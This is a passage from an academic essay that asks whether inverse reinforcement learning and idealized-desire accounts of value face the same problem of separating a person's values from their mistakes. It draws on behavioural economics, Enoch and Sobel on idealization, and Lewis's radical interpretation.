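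| Deleted choices | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| None | No pair ranked |
| 7 | Cake and fruit both above yoghurt, but not ranked against each other |
| 7, and those with cake in front (1 and 5) | Fruit, cake, yoghurt |
| 7, and those with fruit in front (2 and 6) | Cake, fruit, yoghurt |

Bernheim and Rangel would delete choice 7 because Ruth was wrong about what was on the menu. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors prefer being hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in non-suspect situations. Evidence that a situation is suspect can come from sources other than choices, such as a test of what the person knew or a scan that shows damage to the brain's visual system.

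Deleting the choices that depend on the display is harder to justify, because Ruth can see both desserts and knows what they are. If she neglects whatever is at the back, that is a reason to delete choices 1, 2, 5 and 6 together. No remaining menu would then offer both cake and fruit, so no remaining choice would count against either ranking, and the definition would rank each dessert above the other. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by requiring that every finite menu remain in *G* under at least one condition.

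They consider other grounds for deleting choices and find problems with each. An economist could keep the choices that form a consistent pattern, but Ruth's choices become consistent if we delete those made under either display, and any single choice is consistent on its own. An economist could go by the majority, but would have to decide what to count. If the canteen puts cake in front four days a week, Ruth chooses cake at most lunches, but counting each type of display once gives a tie. People may also decide best under a rare condition.

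Asking Ruth which of her choices to respect would add another choice, also made under some condition. Bernheim and Rangel make this point about a conflict over time like Nadia's. A person has to decide before the moment arrives whether to respect her calm choice or the one she makes in the moment, so her decision is itself a calm choice. One could ask her whether to trust that decision, but each answer would raise the same question again.

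In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel use neuroscience to argue that repeated drug use damages the brain system that learns which cues predict a reward. They conclude that economists should disregard choices that addicts make in the presence of those cues. If they are right about the brain, this is a good reason to distrust such choices. But brain evidence can only show that the addict's forecast of the reward was faulty. The rule that choices based on faulty forecasts don't count is a normative assumption, although few people would reject it.

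### Inferring mistakes and preferences together

An economist needs assumptions about welfare even if people never make mistakes. *Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) shows this with a deliberately absurd example. Suppose a woman would get 3 units of happiness from a painful early death if it were unavoidable, 2 from eating cake when she could have chosen death, and 1 from death when she could have had cake. She is perfectly rational and always chooses cake, but she would be happiest if death were unavoidable. Letting her choose between a menu with only cake and a menu with only death wouldn't reveal this, because she could still choose either outcome.

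Economists exclude such cases by assuming that a person's satisfaction with an outcome doesn't depend on which other options were available. This is obviously sensible for death and cake, but less so in other cases. Someone who always shares her money when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and wish she had never had the opportunity. She behaves the same way in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann get a similar result by varying the planner, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin keep the person fully rational and vary only what she values.

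Kőszegi and Rabin are more optimistic about inferring mistakes. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they describe a woman who has just seen a coin land heads three times. She can take a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, or one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. She takes the first, although it pays less on average ($102.50 against $105). After three tails, she likewise takes a bet that pays more on heads, even though it pays less on average. With no previous flips, she takes the bets that pay more on average.

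If she values money equally however the coin lands, these choices show that she believes the gambler's fallacy, that tails is "due" after a run of heads. If she also cares only about the average payment, she must think the probability of tails is above 35/65, or about 0.54.

This mistake can help reveal a preference. After three heads, she would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges in the outcome she thinks more likely. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude from this choice that she likes oranges more than apples, even though the choice doesn't serve that preference well.

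Her choices would also make sense if she made no mistake and simply enjoyed betting on tails after heads. In that case, we couldn't infer from her choice of fruit bet which fruit she likes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, call such preferences "wacky" and prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it is simple and explains behaviour in many settings. These are good reasons, but they still have to assume that her taste for money doesn't depend on the coin.

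In Kőszegi and Rabin's method, the economist makes a minimal assumption about preferences so that bets reveal beliefs, compares those beliefs with the true probabilities, and then looks for a general theory of the errors. The method works best where there is a true probability. They extend it to people's predictions of their own behaviour. A hungry diner may bet that she will order a full meal next week, and one who has just eaten may bet on a starter, although what they order will depend on how hungry they are then.

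They also cite a 2002 experiment in which heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug. Addicts who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving one, even though the future situation was the same. Kőszegi and Rabin infer that people underestimate cravings they are not currently feeling. That is plausible, but as with the mug, the difference between the prices doesn't by itself show which price is wrong.

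They concede that no data seem able to show whether someone who chose *x* from a menu would have been happier choosing *y* from the same menu. They think this hardly matters for welfare economics, which can compare how well people do with different menus. It does matter to anyone who wants to call the choice of *x* a mistake.

### Cake, fruit and the perfect reasoner

Many behavioural economists go further than deleting a few choices and try to reconstruct a person's error-free preferences, an approach Infante and colleagues call preference purification. In a well-known version, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They apply this test to a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever the director displays most prominently.

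Suppose Joe takes cake when the cake is prominent and fruit when the fruit is. Infante and colleagues argue that even if he had everything on Thaler and Sunstein's list, his choice could still depend on the display. Joe cares about his health, his appearance and life's small pleasures, and has to weigh them against each other. Good reasoning may not determine exactly how much weight each deserves, and the display can influence the weights by drawing his attention to one of these concerns. If so, removing Joe's errors wouldn't reveal a single underlying preference. An economist who expects to find one is assuming that Joe contains an inner rational agent with a settled preference.

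Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. Energy companies often sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. An economist can rank the tariffs by price without asking how a customer sees them, but has no comparable way to rank cake against fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticized the philosopher Daniel Hausman's defence of preference purification, and he replied that it doesn't require an inner agent. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) sets out his reply and answers it. Hausman imagines a Joe who is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can then use what matters most to the actual Joe to infer that he prefers fruit, and he can confirm or dispute our account. Hausman also suggests experiments that present the options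 without bias. He thinks the remaining objections are the familiar ones that purified preferences are hard to discover and that a government that acts on them may not respect people's autonomy.

Infante and colleagues respond by describing Joe more fully. He values resolve but also spontaneity, and thinks a person can be too bound by past resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. If we ask him which situation best represents his true self, his answer may also depend on where we ask him. Infante and colleagues doubt that unbiased experiments are possible, because even two standard methods can give conflicting results. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one but put a higher price on the other.

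Hausman's argument is convincing for the Joe he describes, whose regrets all favor the same choice. Infante and colleagues describe a different Joe, and how many people resemble each is partly an empirical question. Even for Hausman's Joe, someone has to decide that his regret after eating counts for more than his appetite beforehand. For the other Joe, Bernheim and Rangel's *P*\* would leave cake and fruit unranked unless someone gave a reason to exclude his choices under one of the displays.

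### Patience, rewards and beliefs

Economists also use dynamic discrete choice models to study decisions in which each choice affects later ones, such as when to replace an engine. Rawat and Rust trace the main negative results about what choices can reveal to Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Choice frequencies reveal only the differences in total value between options, and total value combines the immediate reward, the discount factor (the weight given to later rewards) and the person's beliefs about what will happen. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in a model with ten states and two actions, while the choice frequencies provide ten numbers.

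An invented example shows how these can offset each other. Three managers each decide whether to replace an engine at a cost of 10 units. A new engine will actually save 12 units next year. For simplicity, nothing after next year matters, keeping the old engine is worth 0, and the managers follow the Boltzmann formula with a coefficient of 1.

| | Patient | Impatient, enjoys new engines | Impatient, overestimates the saving |
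|---|---|---|---|
| Cost now | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Enjoyment now | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Saving he expects next year | 12 | 12 | 21.6 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of replacing, as he sees it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of replacing | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Value of replacing, given the real saving | 0.8 | 0.8 | −4 |

Their choices are identical, but replacing the engine is a mistake only for the manager who overestimates the saving.

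Additional restrictions can separate some of these explanations. Suppose the government offers a rebate of 2 units, payable next year. The patient manager now replaces the engine 93 per cent of the time, and the two impatient ones 86 per cent of the time. If the rebate changes nothing else and the managers expect to receive it, an economist can use it to measure patience, but not to distinguish between the two impatient managers. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 proof that economists can recover the discount factor from behaviour if people's beliefs are accurate and their rewards satisfy certain restrictions.

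Another common restriction sets the reward for one option, such as doing nothing, to a known value in every state. Once the discount factor and beliefs are also known, this determines all the other rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that which value is used doesn't affect comparisons between policies as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. But if the person doesn't choose the way the model assumes, the method still returns a precise reward function, and it may differ from the person's own.

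Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This assumption rules out the manager's mistaken belief that he will save 21.6, so an economist would conclude that he enjoys new engines. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded events, without an explicit model of the environment, implicitly make the same assumption.

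The alternative is to fix the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis that assumes a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the study infers how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. It attributes poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. Kőszegi and Rabin similarly assume that the woman's taste for money doesn't depend on the coin. If some servers also enjoyed hitting spectacular serves, the same data would imply different beliefs.

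Rawat and Rust conclude that uniquely inferring both rewards and beliefs requires strong prior assumptions about them, and that predictions about new situations then depend on assumptions that are hard to verify.

These models can still predict well. Rawat and Rust mention a 2006 study in which a model fitted only to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is evidence that the model describes behaviour correctly, but it is weaker evidence about welfare. A model of either impatient manager would correctly predict how both respond to the rebate, even though a new engine benefits one and harms the other.

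## Whether the two problems are the same underdetermination

Anyone who chooses a rationality assumption or a set of idealization conditions has to separate a person's values from her mistakes. Here is the argument that both choices pose the same problem.

1. Nothing in a person's behaviour or attitudes labels which parts of them are errors.
2. IRL can't get from behaviour to values without such labels, and extrapolation can't correct a person without them.
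3. In both cases, incompatible sets of labels fit all the facts about the person.
4. So in both cases, someone has to supply labels that those facts don't.
5. So a single gap, between the facts about a person and a standard for judging them, lies behind both problems.

### Testing the premises

People do label some of their own errors. Mia may call her coffee drinking a bad habit, and many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed lottery choices that broke rules they had endorsed. But people's labels conflict and change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox, the lottery puzzle described earlier. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1983 study in which the order of the questions affected how people assessed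 their own values. An observer who relies on these labels still has to decide which ones to trust.

False beliefs are an exception. Fred's belief that the diamond is in box A is an error, whatever anyone thinks about values, because the diamond is in box B. In extrapolation, a programmer with a full description of Fred's mind can find and correct that belief, but an IRL observer who sees only his requests for box A can't. So the facts available in extrapolation are enough to identify more errors than those available in IRL.

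Extrapolation also involves choices that have nothing to do with errors. A year with hunters lowers Fred's concern for wild animals without showing that his earlier concern was a mistake. The programmer has to decide whether the extrapolation includes that year and when it stops, and a complete list of Fred's errors would not settle either question.

The claim that incompatible labels "fit all the facts" also means something different in each case. Two accounts of Mia fit her policy because each reproduces it, as the equation *p*(*R*) = π requires of every account. An idealization procedure starts from Fred, but its output doesn't have to match anything. A programmer could add a test, for example that the actual Fred must accept the result once he hears the explanation, but that would be another idealization condition.

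Even if both problems involve a gap, it may not be the same gap. If it is the same, filling it in either problem should also fill it in the other. If everyone agreed on a person's extrapolated values, we could treat those values as her reward function, though this would be a poor account of Fred the hunter-gatherer. If everyone instead agreed on her planner, that would settle at most what she values now, not how education, age or other people may change her values. The argument that the gaps are the same therefore fails at its last step unless idealization only removes errors.

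### "Is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann, who see their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", also express it in terms of probability. How strongly a policy π supports a reward function *R* depends on

$$P(\pi \mid R)=\sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

where *P*(*p*) is the probability of each planner. Suppose Mia drinks coffee when tired, and an observer considers two planners. One picks the drink she prefers, and the other picks the opposite when she is tired. If the observer thinks coffee and water equally likely to be her favourite, and gives the first planner a probability of 0.9, the probability that she prefers coffee is also 0.9. With a probability of 0.1 for the first planner, it falls to 0.1. Nothing she does can show which starting probability was right.

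*The Specification Trap* extends the point to every method that trains AI on human choices. Someone who ranks one answer above another may be expressing a deep moral commitment, following a whim, conforming, misunderstanding the options or trying to steer the AI, and the recorded ranking is the same in each case. An engineer could assume that people have a utility function and use the data only to estimate it, but the paper argues that this just moves the gap to the assumption, which is itself a normative commitment.

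Most items on that list, however, differ in psychological fact. Whether the person misread the options is a matter of fact, even if the ranking doesn't reveal it, and someone could find out by asking. Hume's gap appears at the next step, when someone has to decide whether a commitment should count for more than a whim. The theorem applies even where no question of "ought" arises. For example, a cleaning robot's code may assign 1 to clean floors and 0 to dirty ones, but its movements alone would still fit every possible reward function.

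The theorem directly establishes only a gap between behaviour and its causes. That gap becomes one between "is" and "ought" once an observer uses the inferred reward function to decide what to do for a person.

### Enoch's watch

An observer who concludes that the robot values dirty floors is wrong, and anyone who reads its code can prove it. IRL usually treats people the same way. It presupposes a hidden reward function, so a rationality assumption can lead to a right or a wrong answer. On the idealized-desire accounts of value described earlier, also called idealizing subjectivism, whatever the procedure returns is correct because the procedure returned it. The programmer who chooses the procedure would then have no independent correct answer to find, whereas the IRL observer would be missing information.

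David Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) turns this feature of subjectivism into an objection. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm, because any reading would be right. Enoch argues that subjectivists have the same difficulty. They want to give people more information before consulting their desires, but they deny that there is an independent truth about value which better-informed desires would track.

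*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) presents this as a dilemma for subjectivists. They could count people's actual desires, which fits the spirit of their view but gives hopeless results, or idealized desires, which gives better results but seems to require independent facts about value. Enoch doesn't accept better results as a sufficient defence, because one could devise many theories that give the right results. He also denies that people's habit of imagining an option vividly before judging it supports subjectivism. He thinks they do this because they take themselves to be finding out about independent values. He allows that subjectivists could avoid his objection by openly proposing to revise the ordinary notion of value, and Sobel points out that many leading subjectivists propose this.

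Sobel's main reply compares idealization to a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, researchers might clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours. They could do all this without any view about which flavour should win. The precautions help her learn what each flavour is really like, which is not a fact about value. In Sobel's view, idealization likewise helps people learn what their options are really like when they face larger choices. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option, so a subjectivist has good reason to discount it.

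He also doubts that subjectivists idealize to reach answers they already believe. Anyone with that aim would be unlikely to choose full information, since nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, Enoch observes that such theories rarely count all our actual responses and instead privilege some of them.

If Sobel is right, facts about the options settle some idealization conditions. A procedure is defective if it leaves Fred with a false belief about the boxes, and so is a taste test that starts just after someone has brushed her teeth. But these facts leave many other conditions open. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams asked only that the idealized person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis asked for a perfectly accurate imagination. In earlier work, Sobel doubted that anyone could accurately foresee every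 option. A person who has had many first kisses can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody would. And even if Nadia knows exactly how the pastry and the cake taste and how the wait feels, she might prefer the cake on day 0 and the pastry on day 1.

A recent version of the view deliberately leaves part of the standard open. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) holds that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, when rational, she would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact. He starts with a thin notion of rationality, roughly taking effective means to one's ends. People can then refine and negotiate this notion in light of their experience and social circumstances, and he doesn't assume that all rational people would agree. Negotiation may produce a sensible standard, but people would partly be choosing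 it. An IRL observer could use the same standard to decide which of Mia's choices to treat as errors.

### If people have no hidden reward function

The robot has a reward function because a programmer wrote one. People have cravings, plans, ideals and regrets that often conflict, and nobody has found a complete reward function among them. Infante and colleagues criticize economists for assuming that people have an inner rational agent with such a function, and Armstrong regards preferences as an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose.

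If they are right, an observer who gives Mia a reward function is also stipulating what she prefers. "She likes water but has a craving for coffee" and "she likes coffee when tired" would be two summaries of a mind that has neither as a settled preference. IRL would then have no more of a target than extrapolation does, and we could ask of both, as Enoch does with the watch, why we should correct for a bias if no preference lies behind it.

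The theorem holds whether or not a hidden reward function exists. Even if Mia has none, there are still facts about whether she enjoys the coffee and whether she noticed that there was water, and a rationality assumption can be wrong about them. So for human beings, IRL is probably part discovery and part stipulation.

### Predictions and choices

A given procedure would return a definite result, even if nobody knows what it is. In the hunting example, suppose two programmers both predict that Fred will support a ban. The one who puts the year with the animals first is wrong, and the one who puts the year with the hunters first is right. They can calculate whose prediction is true, but they can't settle by calculation which order to use.

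In extrapolation, the open question is which procedure to choose, not what Fred would want. IRL has the same structure. Once an observer has chosen a planner, mathematics determines which reward functions fit Mia's policy, and the open question is which planner to choose. In this respect, the comparison supports the argument that the two problems are the same.

But the programmer must specify the procedure completely. "What Fred would want after fifty years of education" may have no single answer, just as the question of what he would have eaten for lunch if he had grown up elsewhere has no answer until we specify where. The programmer can fill in the missing details, which adds conditions to the list, or leave them to chance and get a range of results.

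### Changing the person

Mia and her policy stay the same however long an observer thinks about her, and the reward function is supposed to describe her as she is. Idealized Fred, however, has learned and lived through things that the actual Fred has not, and has perhaps stopped hunting. One could say that extrapolation, unlike IRL, is about what someone else would value in the person's place.

Subjectivists can reply that the idealized person only helps to describe the actual one. In Sobel's example, butter pecan ice cream may suit someone who has never tried it and doesn't want any. If it does, he is already disposed to like it, just as dry sugar is already soluble in water. On this reading, extrapolation also describes people as they are, including how they would respond to new information and experience.

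The reply works well for ice cream and for Fred's diamond, where the person changes very little, but less well as the changes grow. Almost any solid will melt if we make it hot enough, and we learn little from that about how it behaves at room temperature. Likewise, if Fred would love mathematics after fifty years of study and with a much larger brain, we may learn more from that about the study and the brain than about Fred. Standard IRL assumes a fixed reward function, so no comparable question arises about how much change to allow.

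Both methods raise a related question. When someone's desires change during extrapolation, we may want to know whether the change corrected an error or replaced a value. We can't tell without an account of what the person valued beforehand, as with Nadia's course of education. The extrapolation problem therefore includes the IRL problem, but deciding how far to develop a person is a separate problem.

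### How far the possible answers range

If an observer places no restrictions on the planner, people could want the opposite of what they seem to want. Recognisable idealizations of a person appear to cover a much smaller range of desires. We can imagine a better-informed Mia who gives up coffee, but it is hard to imagine one who devotes her life to making herself miserable.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned the practical importance of the IRL result on similar grounds. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* recounts his example, a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell thought it ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agrees, but the theorem shows only that the moves alone don't rule out this explanation, not that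 it is plausible. We rule it out because we assume that a grandmaster in an important match wants to win and knows how.

The comparison of ranges is also unfair because it includes every possible planner but only the recognisable idealizations. With no limits on planners or procedures, both ranges include everything. If we allow only planners that resemble human psychology, both ranges shrink. For Nadia, the plausible planners and the plausible idealizations gave the same two answers.

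The word "recognisable" needs a standard too. We could require that enough of the actual person's memories, traits and desires survive. Psychologists might be able to measure this, but someone would have to decide which traits matter and how many are enough. We could instead ask whether the actual person would regard the idealized one as an improved version of herself. Her answer is a fact, but letting it settle the matter is a normative assumption. Some standards are much easier to defend than others, and few people would dispute a rule that excludes Yudkowsky's potted plant, but the facts about the person don't determine any of these standards on their own.

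One range might be wider than the other even with equally strict standards. The programmer knows the person's whole mental state, which rules out some accounts that fit her behaviour. But new experiences can create values that no account of her present behaviour would include. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Charity

Philosophers of mind and language have studied a similar problem under the name of radical interpretation. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would behave in other circumstances, and wants to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis's real question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out.

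Lewis proposes six principles, two of which matter most here. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to represent him as believing and desiring what he ought to, allowing for his history. If his evidence was misleading, the interpreter should attribute to him the false beliefs that we would have formed in his place. The philosopher Donald Davidson also relied on charity, looking for a theory that makes a speaker consistent, mostly right about the world and "a lover of the good" by the interpreter's standards.

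For Lewis, these principles partly define belief and desire, so a set of states counts as someone's beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to them. An account of Kasparov's whole career as a long series of failed attempts to lose would then be more than improbable, because the states it describes wouldn't be desires. Lewis's view therefore excludes most reversed and degenerate accounts of a person without relying on the simplicity argument that Armstrong and Mindermann criticize.

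That makes a rationality assumption less arbitrary, because nobody is free to decide what "desire" means. Lewis insists that the principles come from common sense, not specialist science, since everyone shares the concept of desire. Jackman defends a version of charity by arguing that the process of interpretation itself supplies the reasons for it. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) calls his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", since Karl is not a unique being. This fits the earlier point that a planner that works for many people is more informative than one built for a single person.

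But charity doesn't settle the difficult cases. Both explanations of Nadia's behaviour make her sensible apart from one lapse. An interpreter who thinks people ought to be patient will find it more charitable to treat her impatience as a bias, and one who thinks they ought to live in the moment will prefer the other explanation. Lewis anticipates the complaint that what Karl ought to desire is only our opinion, and asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply to someone who wants no standard at all, but it doesn't answer an interpreter who holds a different standard from ours.

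Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make a similar point in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. Three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence could all interpret the same woman charitably and reach different conclusions. Defenders of Lewis and Davidson hope that mathematics can narrow the choice. Ethan Bolker proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can deduce degrees of belief and desire that represent them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that methods based on existing theorems like Bolker's either leave several interpretations open, don't apply to ordinary people, or need information that the interpreter can't have. For instance, a preference for tea over coffee is already a mental state, so an interpreter who starts with only physical facts would first have to infer it.

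Charity also helps somewhat with idealization. Lewis suggests that roughly the same basic values should produce our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's desires when combined with his. Replacing Karl's false beliefs with true ones while keeping those values gives a simple idealization procedure, which works for Fred and the diamond. But Lewis grants that training can change a person's basic values, for example by teaching him to like raw eel, and Lewis sets such effects aside where common sense can't predict them. A principle for identifying Karl's current desires doesn't determine which training he should receive.

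### Missing facts and missing standards

Two people can disagree about whether a hill is a mountain for either of two reasons. They may agree that a mountain is at least 600 metres high but not know the height of the hill, in which case a surveyor can settle the disagreement. Or they may know that the hill is 450 metres high, but one sets the limit at 300 metres and the other at 600, which a surveyor can't settle.

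Underdetermination is evidential when there is a fact but the data don't settle it, as with the unmeasured hill. It is constitutive when there is no fact until someone chooses a standard, as with the limit for mountains. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson draw a related distinction between interpreters who discover what a person believes and desires and those who construct it. They read Lewis in the first way and find hints of the second in Davidson. Even Lewis allows for some constitutive underdetermination, since he holds that a question about Karl's desires has no determinate answer if all the physical facts leave it open.

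Whether IRL and extrapolation have the same problem depends on what values are.

| View of a person's values | IRL | Extrapolation | How the problems compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| They already exist in the person, and idealization only uncovers them | Evidential | Evidential | The same |
| They are what remains after removing errors, by a standard someone must choose | Constitutive | Constitutive | The same |
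| What is good for a person doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes | Evidential | Evidential | The same kind |
| Present preferences are an interpretation, and idealization can create new values | Constitutive | Constitutive | The same kind |
| A hidden reward function exists, but the idealized self's values are the ones that count | Evidential | Constitutive | Only analogous |

In the first two rows, both methods seek the present person's values without her errors. They may use different evidence, but a correct list of errors, or an agreed standard of error, would solve both problems. The argument that the two problems are the same succeeds completely only in these rows.

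Enoch's watch makes sense on the view in the third row. A programmer would choose idealization conditions to make people more reliable judges of an independent truth, and could choose badly. But IRL would be used to find what Mia pursues, and extrapolation to find what is really good for her. Someone could know one without knowing the other, so these are separate gaps of the same kind. In the fourth row, people have to choose a standard twice, once to interpret a person's present preferences and again to decide how those preferences may develop. The last row combines the usual assumption in IRL with idealizing subjectivism, and there the two problems are alike only in the form of their equations.

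Different things about a person can fit different rows. Fred's wish for the diamond fits the first row well, because he wanted the diamond all along and was mistaken about a fact. Nadia's impatience is closer to the second, at least if no further fact about her mind settles whether it is a bias. The educated Fred's love of mathematics belongs in the fourth or fifth, unless its value is independent of his attitudes. A scan of Fred's brain might reveal what he believed about the boxes, but not how many years of education he ought to have before his wishes count.

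## Whether data, access to the mind or the person's own view can replace the assumption

An observer who doesn't want to choose a rationality assumption could try to learn it from data, look for it in the brain, or ask the person. A programmer who doesn't want to choose idealization conditions could try the same things.

### Learning biases from behaviour

The program in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* infers an agent's biases and preferences together from the route it takes through a small grid of streets to a restaurant. It considers many possible agents, which differ in how much they like each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how noisily they choose and how steeply they discount later rewards. It initially treats all values of each trait within set limits as equally likely, then uses Bayes' theorem to give more probability to the agents that were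 more likely to take the observed route.

Some of these agents discount hyperbolically, so a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent prefers $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 to it and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day it changes its mind, much as Nadia does about the cake, and takes the $100.

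One agent sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. It could have reached another branch of the same shop sooner, so a simple liking for doughnuts doesn't explain the route. The program infers that either the agent's choices are very noisy or it didn't foresee the temptation. If it didn't foresee the temptation, it must prefer the café to the doughnuts, because it set out for the café, but not by much, because it stopped for doughnuts instead.

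The program can infer a preference that conflicts with most of an agent's choices. When an agent eats doughnuts on two trips and at the café on one, the program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model that doesn't allow for this kind of inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The 0.59 depends partly on the prior probability of very noisy agents, and would be higher if that prior were lower.

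Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to rate explanations of such routes. The highest-rated explanations were that the agent had given in to temptation or had taken a detour to avoid it. Participants had already seen two trips that suggested the agent preferred the café, which made temptation a natural reading. Their agreement with the program is good evidence that it reasons about these cases as people do, but weaker evidence that giving in was an error.

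The program's most important assumption is that discounting is part of the planner. Evans and colleagues could instead have treated the wait as something the agent really dislikes, as in the second explanation of Nadia's behaviour. The same route would then imply that the agent prefers a nearby doughnut to a more distant café and failed to foresee how much the wait would bother it. They also chose which biases to include. Superstition is not one of them, so the program would classify an agent that avoids left turns out of superstition as noisy, ignorant or impatient.

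### Learning the whole planner

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to infer rewards without listing a person's biases in advance. The researchers trained a differentiable planner, a program with many adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers gradually until its output matched the person's behaviour. Learning the planner could infer rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner only approximates exact planning, and the approximation lost far more accuracy than the learning gained. The researchers recommend combining flexible learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

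Better software may reduce that loss, but it can't remove the need for an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two that researchers have used to learn planners. One is that the person is close to noisily rational, so training starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data. A planner paired with the opposite reward function would fit the data equally well, and training avoids that pair only because it starts far from it.

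The other is that the person's rewards in some tasks are already known, so that a program can learn the planner from those tasks and apply it to others. Suppose Nadia plays a game in which she can take 6 points today or 10 tomorrow, and she takes the 6. An engineer who assumes that a point is worth the same to her on any day will conclude that her planner discounts delayed rewards. This planner, when applied to desserts, implies that she really prefers the cake. But if waiting for points is itself unpleasant for her, she may have made no mistake in the game, and the engineer has taught the program to treat a value as a bias. Or she may be impatient about points but patient about cake.

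More recent work changes who or what supplies this knowledge. In Horter and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a language model replaced the engineer in judging which comparisons looked biased. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) observed that any method of this kind has to assume a model of how people form preferences, and tested whether people can be influenced to express preferences that fit the assumed model more closely. Teaching someone how to answer a question needn't change what they care about, and it could make their answers much easier to interpret. But to show that the teaching changed only the answers, a researcher needs an independent way to know the values behind them.

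### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things that their behaviour never reveals. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, which most people have never had occasion to show. He is nevertheless confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, shares this wish, because a scorpion would threaten other things the cousin surely values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI should make the same kind of inference, from a person's known values to their unknown ones. He represents the value of an outcome *o* as

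$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Here *r*(*o*) is what the outcome *o* is worth to the person for its own sake, and the impact is how much *o* changes the expected value of another outcome *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, according to the person's beliefs.

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. Her expected value is −30 without the vaccine and −10 with it, so the vaccine is worth 20 to her if she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake. An AI that knew her beliefs and her dislike of flu could predict that she would want the vaccine.

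Reasoning in the other direction is less certain. An AI given only the fact that vaccination is worth 20 to Miriam can't determine why. She may dislike flu at −100 and believe that the vaccine cuts her risk by 20 percentage points, or dislike flu at −400 and believe that the vaccine cuts her risk by 5 points. Or she may not mind flu at all and take pride in being someone who gets vaccinated.

Her other values can help separate these explanations. If she hates flu, she will probably also want to wash her hands and avoid sick colleagues, so a wrong estimate should conflict with other values in the network. Studying one choice at a time doesn't provide this check. However, the formula still holds if every value in the network changes sign, because both sides of the equation change sign together. The network alone therefore can't exclude the reversed account of Miriam, on which she wants flu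 and consistently acts against her own wishes. De Font-Reaulx excludes it by assuming that people are instrumentally rational, meaning that they value what they expect to bring about other things they value.

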